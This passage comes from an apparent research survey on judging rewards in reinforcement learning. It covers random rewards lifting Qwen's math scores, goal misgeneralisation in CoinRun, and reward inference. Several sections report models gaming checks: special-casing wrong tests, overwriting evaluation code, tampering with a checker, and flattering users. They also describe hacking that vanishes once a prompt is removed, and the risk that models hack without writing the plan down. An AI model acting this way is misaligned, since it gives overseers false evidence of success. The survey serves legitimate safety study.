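### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues' main explanation is contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
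| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, while Llama correctly answered 2.4%. It is hard to see how Qwen could answer so many without having seen the problems before.

If memory explains the gain, the gain should disappear on new problems. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has new problems each year. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits the contamination explanation, but each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

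Wu and colleagues ran a more direct test with problems that could not have leaked. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long arithmetic expressions that a program generated with random numbers. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

They conclude that contamination, rather than the model's general strength in mathematics, is the main cause, because a strong model should have improved on new problems too. The result is weaker evidence against the idea of amplified habits, because long decimal arithmetic is very different from a competition problem, and code that the model can't run may not help much with such arithmetic. The two experiments therefore differ in more than whether the model had seen the problems.

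Memorised answers can't fully explain the higher scores either. Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers, and therefore the answers, in well-known problems. But when they retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised methods for familiar kinds of problem as well as particular answers, and random rewards could bring out both.

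### Looking for memory inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation in the trained networks. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text, at several stages of training on the incorrect reward. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the full text, questions included. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. They interpret the split in Qwen as a sign that the model forms a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, which weakens its ordinary language modelling.

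Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original now answered correctly. Copying worked well up to layers 18 to 20 and abruptly stopped working at layer 21. The same procedure recovered almost no correct answers in Llama. By strengthening or weakening particular units in the layers they had identified, they could also raise or lower Qwen's score on the tests they considered contaminated.

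These interventions are good evidence about which parts of the network produce the new correct answers. They are weaker evidence that the answers come from memory, because Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model now solves by writing code instead of prose would also count. Yan and colleagues analysed MATH-500 and MinervaMath because scores on these two tests had changed most, but Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen could complete only 0.4% of the MinervaMath problems. Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues regard as clean. The same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and they suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better.

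### Whether clipping is strong enough

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. They repeated the random-reward training with Shao and colleagues' settings and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. From this they calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

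This calculation is inconclusive because it compares sizes and ignores direction. The ordinary part averages to zero, while the correction may keep pointing the same way. If the ordinary part is independent from one update to the next, its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so the total from a constant correction one seventeenth its size would match it after 17², or 289, updates. The true ratio could be higher than 17, which would increase the number of updates needed.

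Experiments by Chen and colleagues are a bigger problem for the clipping account. In several runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the MATH-500 score often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping did make the model's outputs more predictable, as Shao and colleagues had argued, but the score could still rise without clipping, even as the outputs became more varied.

Chen and colleagues propose that the strength of the model matters instead. Suppose that n of the 16 responses to a problem are correct. Random rewards then divert some of the advantage that correct responses should have received, and the average loss is

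n × (16 − n) / 16

The average loss is 4 when half of the responses are correct, 3 when twelve are and 0.9 when fifteen are. A strong model loses less, so its training should be smoother. But the formula also gives 0.9 when only one response is correct, and at every value of n the average loss equals all the advantage that correct rewards would have provided, so on average random rewards do not push the model towards correct answers. The theory helps to explain why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but not why they improve.

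Outside the Qwen family, Chen and colleagues tested a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Trained on random rewards without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The gain is therefore not limited to Qwen, but this case can't rule out contamination, because they note that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B provides better evidence that contamination alone is not enough, since it may have seen the same problems but did not achieve similar gains in their runs. Shao and colleagues had found that it did gain, but more slowly.

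### The same coin flips with a different learner

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards as a measuring method. They prove that rewards that are independent of everything the model does carry no information about which answers are correct. Any average gain must therefore reflect what the starting model can already do with the training inputs. They apply the method to saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems.

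Mao and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the responses it trains on. They took two versions of a model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had also seen 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Each version wrote a set of responses, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. Both versions then trained on each set with the same rewards, 16 times for each combination of version and set.

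| Responses written by | Learner | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets. Both learners received the same responses, so response quality can't explain this difference, and Chen and colleagues' account is at best incomplete. However, the result in the second row depends heavily on one run, which went from 13.5% to 80.0% and contributes 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The last row doesn't depend on a single run in this way.

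The effect of random rewards also depended on the prompts. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no problems to learn from, so in the successful runs training probably made it better at using a skill it already had.

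These results show that random rewards can help on problems that no model has memorised, and in an OLMo model, but they don't show that random rewards do so reliably. When each version wrote its own responses during training, the average gains for the twelve versions from this later stage ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points, and only three exceeded 10 points. Picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers, so only the average gain measures the effect of random rewards alone.

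### What researchers still disagree about

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) do not settle why random rewards raise scores. They list clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations, and note that the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. The sharpest disagreement is about clipping, where two teams with nearly the same set-up report opposite effects. Results vary so much between seeds that either team may have done too few runs.

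It is also unclear how much of the 21.4 points comes from better formatting, more use of code or recalled answers. Each could contribute, and they overlap, because a model that changes how it answers may also recall an answer it previously failed to produce. Nobody has yet measured their separate contributions in one experiment that used the same prompt and seeds and included both old and new problems.

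Gupta and Joshi find agreement that what a model learned in pretraining can outweigh the quality of the reward, and that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful. This affects many studies, because 44 of the 46 in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Random rewards as a control

The practical remedy is to train a second policy on random rewards, with the same starting model, prompts, settings and number of steps, and to credit the reward being tested only with the improvement beyond that policy's. On MATH-500, the correct reward raised scores by 7.7 points more than the random reward did, and the incorrect reward raised them by 2.7 points more. The format reward raised them by 7.6 points less than the random reward, but its gain of 13.8 points would have looked like a success if it had been compared only with the untrained model.

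The margin of 7.7 points is specific to this model and this test. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage over all the others, and on models that don't benefit from random rewards, the margin is nearly the whole gain from correct rewards. Subtracting the control also doesn't capture everything the model learned from the correct reward, because the two policies evidently reached their scores in different ways. With the correct reward, the share of answers with code rose at first, as it did with the random reward, but later fell as the model became more accurate in plain language.

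Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting baselines trained with random and format rewards, results for more than one family of models, and results on tests written after the models' training data ended. Several families are necessary because a reward's effect depends on the policy that training starts from. New tests are necessary because the baselines don't remove contamination. If a reward is only better than a random reward at bringing out memorised answers, it will still produce higher scores than the baselines on an old test.

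The control should also be run with several seeds. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU hours, so three control runs on each of three starting models would take about 1,700 GPU hours. To make a control for a learned reward model, the experimenter can shuffle its scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the spread of the scores but removes their connection to quality.

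## Correct rewards that produce unintended behaviour

A reward can be correct about everything that occurs in training and still produce a policy that misbehaves. An observer who sees only the behaviour may mistakenly blame the reward. A random reward can also raise a policy's score, even though it contains no information about the task.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right, past monsters and other obstacles.

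In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game with PPO, using 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents got past the obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

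Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that picks at random among three ways of moving right, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

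If the best policy gets every coin, the trained agent falls short by about 41 percentage points. The reward function still gives reward only for the coin, so a policy that maximised it in these levels would collect the coin. The whole shortfall is therefore attributed to training, even though training had worked very well on the levels it used. The opposite happened in the grid studied by Michaud and colleagues, where the learned reward was wrong but the agents behaved well.

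Langosco and colleagues also moved the coin in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of them greatly reduced how often agents ran past it in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. In the changed levels, agents earned nothing for running past the coin. The reward function stayed the same, so this is good evidence that it could teach agents to collect coins and that the original levels were the problem.

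### Other goals that worked in training

The same paper reports three more tasks where the agent kept its skills but used them for something else.

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
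| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last task, the agent needs a key to open a chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the corner of the screen where the keys it already had were displayed.

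The evidence does not clearly show that the CoinRun agent has a single goal, such as reaching the end of the level. PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The same reward therefore produced two networks that generalised differently, and neither followed the coin.

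### Misdirected skill and lost skill

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure for learning systems in general. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new situation still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also led to good results in training.

In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it doesn't know in advance. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for a wrong one. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and repeatedly lost reward, although it could observe the losses. The reward was still correct and the agent was still good at following, but following no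 longer earned reward.

The definition of goal misgeneralisation excludes a model that simply stops behaving competently in a new situation. Shah and colleagues had expected that a language model trained to summarise news might learn to treat stating facts as a goal, and so make up facts when it summarised essays that contained none. In the discussion of *More Examples of Goal Misgeneralization*, one of the researchers recalls that the model did sometimes invent facts, but its behaviour was generally too strange to look like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, so they left the example out of the paper.

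Langosco and colleagues give a mathematical test for the same distinction. They compare how likely the policy's path in the new environment would be for an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over all possible goals, with how likely it would be for a simple device that reacts to what is in front of it, averaged over all such devices. If the path is more likely for the agent and the intended reward is low, the policy has misgeneralised its goal.

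In a 20-by-20 grid, the probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 for a policy that always went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a policy that had learned only one route and otherwise moved at random. Both would earn little reward after a change to the environment, but only the first would look purposeful. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in games like CoinRun researchers have to judge by watching.

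Langosco and colleagues also distinguish this failure from exploiting a faulty reward, in which the policy scores highly on the reward it was trained with. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores poorly on its training reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can occur together, when a designer writes an imperfect reward and the policy generalises badly even by that reward's standard.

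### Training on honest answers only

In all of these cases, the test environment differed from the training environment. However, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) found unintended behaviour on new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was always wrong. An honest solution fails the wrong test, so passing every test requires a hack, meaning code that treats the wrong test as a special case. The researchers first had the model write solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. They sampled up to ten solutions per problem, discarded every hack with the help of a judge model, and inspected the rest by hand, which left 146 honest solutions.

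Fine-tuning a model only on honest solutions works much like giving a reward of 1 to every honest solution and 0 to every hack. When Azarbal and colleagues did this with the original prompt, which encouraged hacking, the model hacked less than before training. When they replaced that prompt in the training data with one that didn't encourage hacking, the model hacked significantly more than before training.

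It hacked nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks. A reader of the post pointed out that this comparison overstates the effect, because the second model's training data paired the hacks with the prompt that encouraged them, so it may have learned mainly to hack when told to. But the increase over the untrained model doesn't depend on this comparison.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. In half of the reasoning texts in the training data, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% of the texts it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In some, it considered a special case and then rejected it. The filter had checked only the final solutions.

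Invented numbers can illustrate how honest examples can have this effect. Suppose that the model reasons about passing the tests in 10% of its answers under an ordinary prompt and in 60% under the encouraging one. It hacks in 45% of the answers with such reasoning and 2.5% of those without it, so 28% of its answers under the encouraging prompt are hacks. After these are removed, 46% of the remaining answers contain reasoning about passing the tests. Training on them with an ordinary prompt teaches the model to reason this way more often, but also to give an honest answer after such reasoning.

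| Under the ordinary prompt | Reasons about passing tests | Hacks after such reasoning | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 45% | 7% |
| After training, if only the reasoning changes | 46% | 45% | 22% |
| After training, if the model also learns to end it honestly | 46% | 10% | 6% |

Whether hacking rises or falls depends on which lesson has the larger effect. This fits the results Azarbal and colleagues got when they trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, hacked less. A model that already reasons about the tests most of the time has little left to learn except the honest endings. But every model hacked more after training with the replaced prompt than after training with the original.

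The results with other models also count against a competing explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a closely related model's outputs through patterns that have no visible connection to the trait. If subliminal learning were the only cause, the effect should not appear in models that didn't write the data. Azarbal and colleagues think subliminal learning may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which showed the largest increase.

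Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than becoming the model's goal. Another reader of the post noted that training clearly makes the written reasoning more likely, but may do so through different internal computations from the ones that first produced it. The experiment doesn't test whether the original computations were strengthened. The simplest check on Azarbal and colleagues' explanation would be to train on the solutions without the reasoning, which they did not do. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and don't believe it is why leading models hack today.

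### How the prompt enters the update

Call the prompt under which the model wrote an output y the writing prompt, and the prompt that accompanies y in training the training prompt. If r(y) is the reward, the average update is

average of r(y) × ∇ log π(y | training prompt), over outputs y from π(· | writing prompt)

The second factor is the change to the network's weights that would make y more likely after the training prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the writing prompt and the training prompt are the same, so a constant reward gives an average update of zero, for the same reason that coin-flip rewards do. If the prompts differ, a constant reward instead makes the model respond to the training prompt more as it had responded to the writing prompt.

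In the experiment with honest solutions, this pushed the model's ordinary behaviour towards its behaviour when told to pass the tests by any means, even without errors in the labels. Filtering out the hacks pushed the other way, but evidently not enough to offset this effect in GPT-4o-mini.

The same effect can also be used in reverse, to reduce misbehaviour. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues generate outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, attach them to a prompt that permits it, and reinforce the model on the result. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour. In the ICML 2026 version, they report that this kept models from learning four kinds of misbehaviour that the training signal mistakenly rewarded: overfitting to the evaluation criteria at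 the expense of good chat responses, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the evaluation code, and flattering users.

Recontextualisation can also slow useful learning. A reader pointed out that in one setting, both the training reward and the true reward were lower with it than with ordinary training. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues agreed, but replied that the training reward still rose substantially, and by more than with a penalty strong enough to prevent the misbehaviour.

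### Permission to hack

A related method, inoculation prompting, leaves the unwanted behaviour in the training data and adds a prompt that requests or permits it. The developer removes this prompt after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the unwanted behaviour becomes tied to a context that doesn't occur in normal use.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles with reinforcement learning. The reward was faulty because a model could earn it by tampering with the checking program instead of solving the puzzle. During training, a note in the prompt told the model about this loophole. Two Qwen models learned to exploit it nearly 100% of the time, but almost never did so once the note was removed.

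Someone who tested these policies without the note would find hardly any hacking and might wrongly approve a reward that had reinforced hacking in almost every training episode. The three experiments used the prompts as follows.

| Experiment | Prompt when the model wrote the outputs | Prompt in training | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions only | Encourages hacking | Doesn't encourage it | More hacking (GPT-4o-mini) |
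| Recontextualisation | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits it | Less misbehaviour |
| Inoculation in the number puzzles | Describes the loophole | Describes the loophole | Almost no hacking without the note |

The prompt can also affect behaviour far from the training task. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that models that learned to hack in coding environments from the company's production training also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, models still learned to hack, but this wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. The reward was the same, so it can't account for the difference. One plausible explanation is that hacking teaches a model something general about ignoring what people want only when it goes against the model's instructions. The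 number-puzzle comparison replicates only part of this result, because it measured hacking on the training task and not behaviour elsewhere.

Inoculation doesn't remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Models trained with a system prompt that described them as malicious and evil behaved normally afterwards when they had no system prompt. But the malicious behaviour easily returned when the models were told "You are evil." It also returned to some degree when they were told that they wrote insecure code, and even when they were told that they wrote secure code.

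*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the ordinary phrase used in inoculation prompting with a specially trained token, to try to stop users from bringing the behaviour back by typing something similar. In one test with a Qwen model, none of 1,040 typed system prompts reproduced the internal state that the token caused. On a programming task, Qwen and OLMo models hard-coded test answers far less often after this training than after ordinary inoculation. But typed descriptions of hard-coding still brought the behaviour back in Qwen and Gemma models. The method also failed on two other tasks, and on one of them models agreed with wrong answers more often than after ordinary inoculation.

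Testing a language model with a single neutral prompt can miss behaviour that a slightly different prompt would reveal, much like testing a CoinRun agent only with the coin at the end of the level.

### Is "correct" too generous?

One can object that the CoinRun reward was never correct in the sense that matters, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same event in every training level. The rewards the agent received fit both goals equally well, so learning the wrong one was hardly a fault in the agent. Langosco and colleagues partly agree. They write that the training levels leave the link between states and rewards underspecified, so the agent will learn the wrong goal unless the learning algorithm happens to favour the right one.

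The reward function does distinguish the two events. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the goal correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. Shah and colleagues similarly describe the feedback in their examples as underspecified but not incorrect. Every reward the agent received was right, and the function would also have given the right reward for a coin in the middle of a level, but the agent never saw one there during training.

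Suppose two designers both want an agent that collects coins. The first rewards getting the coin, and the second mistakenly rewards reaching the end of the level. Both train with the same random seed on the original levels, where the coin is always at the end. Their agents receive the same rewards at the same moments, so every update is the same and so are the final policies. When the coin is moved, both agents run past it. If we divide each agent's shortfall into a part due to the reward and a part due to training, the first designer's comes entirely from training and the second's comes from the reward. But no one could tell from the agents' behaviour, or even their weights, which designer made which agent.

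The two sides agree on these facts but disagree about whether the training data are part of the specification. If the specification is only the function the designer wrote, the careful designer's specification is complete. If it is all the information the optimiser gets about what the designer wants, it includes the levels, and both designers gave the same incomplete specification.

The narrower meaning is more useful for fixing an agent, because the two designers need different repairs. The careful designer can keep the reward and add levels with the coin elsewhere. If the careless designer adds the same levels, the agent will only become better at running past coins. The broader meaning is more useful for predicting what an agent will do, since the optimiser can learn only from rewards it receives.

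It may take very little extra information to distinguish the intended reward from an unintended one. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore, without any reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places. Their method then proposed two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person chose between them by looking at two images, which supplied a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two rewards without the person's choice. The method is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check these results.

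Missing information doesn't explain every case, though. In the keys and chests task, the training data showed clearly that the reward came from opening chests and never from picking up keys. The agent still learned to collect keys it had no use for. In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, so going to the corner didn't always work. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. Even on the broader meaning of "specification", these failures are partly due to which goals are easy for the algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it favours goals that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback than the intended one.

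The objection takes a different form for the honest solutions. Azarbal and colleagues argue that their training data were not underspecified as CoinRun's were, because the test problems came from the same source. A commenter on their post replies that filtering itself changes the distribution, since the model sees no hacks in training but can produce them in the test. One can also object that the labels were perfect only for the solutions, since nobody had labelled the reasoning. Extending the reward to the reasoning would make the specification more complete, but many safety researchers advise against it because a model penalised for writing down a plan to hack may learn to hack without writing it down.

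## Telling a fault in the reward from a fault in the training

In each case below, someone who knew only how the policy behaved could easily have misjudged its reward. Researchers found or at least narrowed down the cause with a further experiment.

| Case | What an observer saw | Tempting verdict | Cause | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal blocks in a grid | Policies did almost as well as ones trained on the true reward | The reward model learned the task | It gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible | Altered images fed to the reward model |
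| AIRL rewards in a maze | The policy trained alongside the reward reached the goal | The reward is good | The reward suited only that policy | Fresh policies trained on the finished reward |
| HalfCheetah | First agents ran better after longer training | Their reward models are better too | Probably too few clips of poor running | Fresh agents trained on the frozen rewards |
| Hungry-Thirsty | Designers settled on a reward after watching their agents | The reward describes the task | Many of the rewards made other behaviour optimal | Near-optimal policies computed by planning |
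| Speed reward in traffic | Small networks merged sensibly | Average speed is a safe reward | Blocking the ramp scored higher | Larger networks trained on the same reward |
| Llama-based reward models | PPO barely improved a Tulu policy | The reward models are poor | Probably a mismatch with the policy's base model or prompts | Best-of-N with the same reward models |
| Random rewards | Qwen's mathematics score rose by 21.4 points | The reward teaches mathematics | The starting model, the training and the test, in disputed proportions | Random rewards on other models and new problems |
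| CoinRun | The agent ran past the coin | The reward is for reaching the end | The coin was always at the end in training | Training levels with the coin elsewhere |

Six of these verdicts are too favourable to the reward and two are too harsh. The cases are not a random sample, so the split doesn't show which mistake is more common. Watching the same policy for longer in the same environment would not have corrected any of these verdicts.

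### One behaviour, many explanations

There is a general reason for this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer what a person wants from what she does. They describe her by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. Someone who knows her policy π perfectly, and nothing else, learns only that

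p(R) = π

This equation has far too many solutions. Any reward at all will fit, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

When researchers judge a reward by a trained policy, the optimiser takes the place of the planner. The behaviour of the CoinRun agent fits at least four explanations:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the end of the level | Finds the policy with the highest reward |
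| −1 for reaching the end of the level | Finds the policy with the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | Runs to the end whatever the reward is |
| 1 for getting the coin | PPO, trained on levels with the coin at the end |

The last row describes what happened. Any explanation can be reversed in the way the second row shows. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so do the opposite reward and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite.

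Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't use simplicity to rule out the strange explanations. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour determine the policy π, so a program for them needs only a short addition to produce π. Given π, another short addition produces the explanation with the zero reward, which is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the signs also takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

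They then argue that the explanation people would accept is probably more complex than the strange ones. It has to include facts about bias that the policy alone doesn't determine, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. This argument is qualitative, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture. The results on simplicity also depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could express the right explanation in a single symbol.

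People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone.

### What more environments and a known planner can recover

Behaviour reveals much more about the reward if we make assumptions about the planner. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter can change the environment. It distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. The first comes from harmless differences in how a reward is written, such as its scale or an added constant. The second arises because behaviour in one environment may not reveal the agent's preferences, and observing the agent in new environments can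 remove this ambiguity.

If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a short procedure recovers the reward. She lets the agent choose between staying in one state and switching to another, which shows which state it values more. One experiment can compare all the states in pairs, so a knockout tournament quickly finds the best state, and a second tournament finds the worst. In every other state, she then lets the agent either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent shows where that state lies between the two extremes. For 1,000 states, ten rounds for each tournament and seven rounds of gambles would place every state to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

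Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add and remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one cell was worth 10 to the agent, five cells were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one cell. Using several mazes is better because a wall that lengthens the route to the best cell can make the agent choose a less valuable one. But no number of mazes can rule out a constant reward, because any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward.

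Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed a known planner that chooses better actions more often but gives every action some chance. They found that even then, behaviour in one environment leaves much of the reward undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n numbers, which correspond to how much the agent values being in each state, can take any values. This is because behaviour in a single environment doesn't separate the reward for an action from the value of where the action leads.

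A second environment or a second discount factor can separate them. Suppose an agent can take a sum now or wait one step for a payment. Its log-odds of waiting equal the difference in value between the two options. It waits 73% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9, and 55% of the time with a discount factor of 0.5. If w is the immediate reward for waiting minus the sum it could take now, and v is the later payment, then

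w + 0.9v = 1

w + 0.5v = 0.2

so v is 2 and w is −0.8. The first observation alone would also have fitted an agent that gets no payment and simply likes waiting.

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two sufficiently different environments or discount factors determines the whole reward up to an added constant. The scale can be recovered because the amount of noise is known, so the frequency of an agent's mistakes shows how much reward they lose. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a second environment doesn't help if potential shaping in either environment can turn the reward into the same new reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of one fixed environment to much more general state and action spaces. Behaviour there still doesn't determine the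 shaping, or the rewards for anything the optimal policy never does.

These guarantees depend on how accurate the assumed planner is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if nothing is known about the planner, observing the agent in more environments may not help, because the agent could be irrational in all of them.

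*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for when ambiguity about a reward is harmless. Data are sufficient for a purpose if all rewards that would produce the same data give the same result for that purpose. A designer can learn enough from the agent that always goes to A to build another agent that can reach A, but not one that can reach only B and C, because the first agent's behaviour doesn't show how B and C are ordered.

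### Scoring two policies on the training objective

Someone who evaluates a reward starts with much more information than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. She already has the proxy reward, so she doesn't have to infer it, and she can compute its value for any behaviour, including behaviour that no agent has shown. She doesn't have the intended reward, but she often knows which of two policies is better, because people can compare the results.

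A researcher can run a simple test by comparing a trained policy that behaves badly with one that behaves better, such as an earlier checkpoint, a policy trained on a different reward or a simple hand-written one. She scores both on everything that training was meant to maximise. For a language model trained with a KL penalty, a policy's score is its average proxy reward minus the penalty.

If the trained policy scores higher on the objective than a better policy does, the objective ranks the two in the wrong order. Missing the better policy is not a fault in the optimiser, since even a perfect optimiser would not choose it over the trained one.

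If the trained policy scores lower than the other policy, training failed to find a policy that scores higher on the objective. The optimiser fell short by at least the gap between the two scores. The reward may still be good or bad, because a third policy could score higher than both and behave terribly. If the scores are equal, the objective doesn't distinguish the two policies, and something else in the training determined which one it produced.

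Suppose β is 0.1 and people clearly prefer the better policy. The trained policy has a KL divergence of 10 from the starting policy and the better one has 20, so their penalties are 1 and 2. The table shows what the experimenter would conclude with each of three reward models.

| Reward model | Reward of trained policy | Reward of better policy | Score of trained policy | Score of better policy | Conclusion |
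|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | The reward model ranks the policies wrongly |
| B | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | The penalty reverses a correct ranking |
| C | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Training missed a policy with a higher score |

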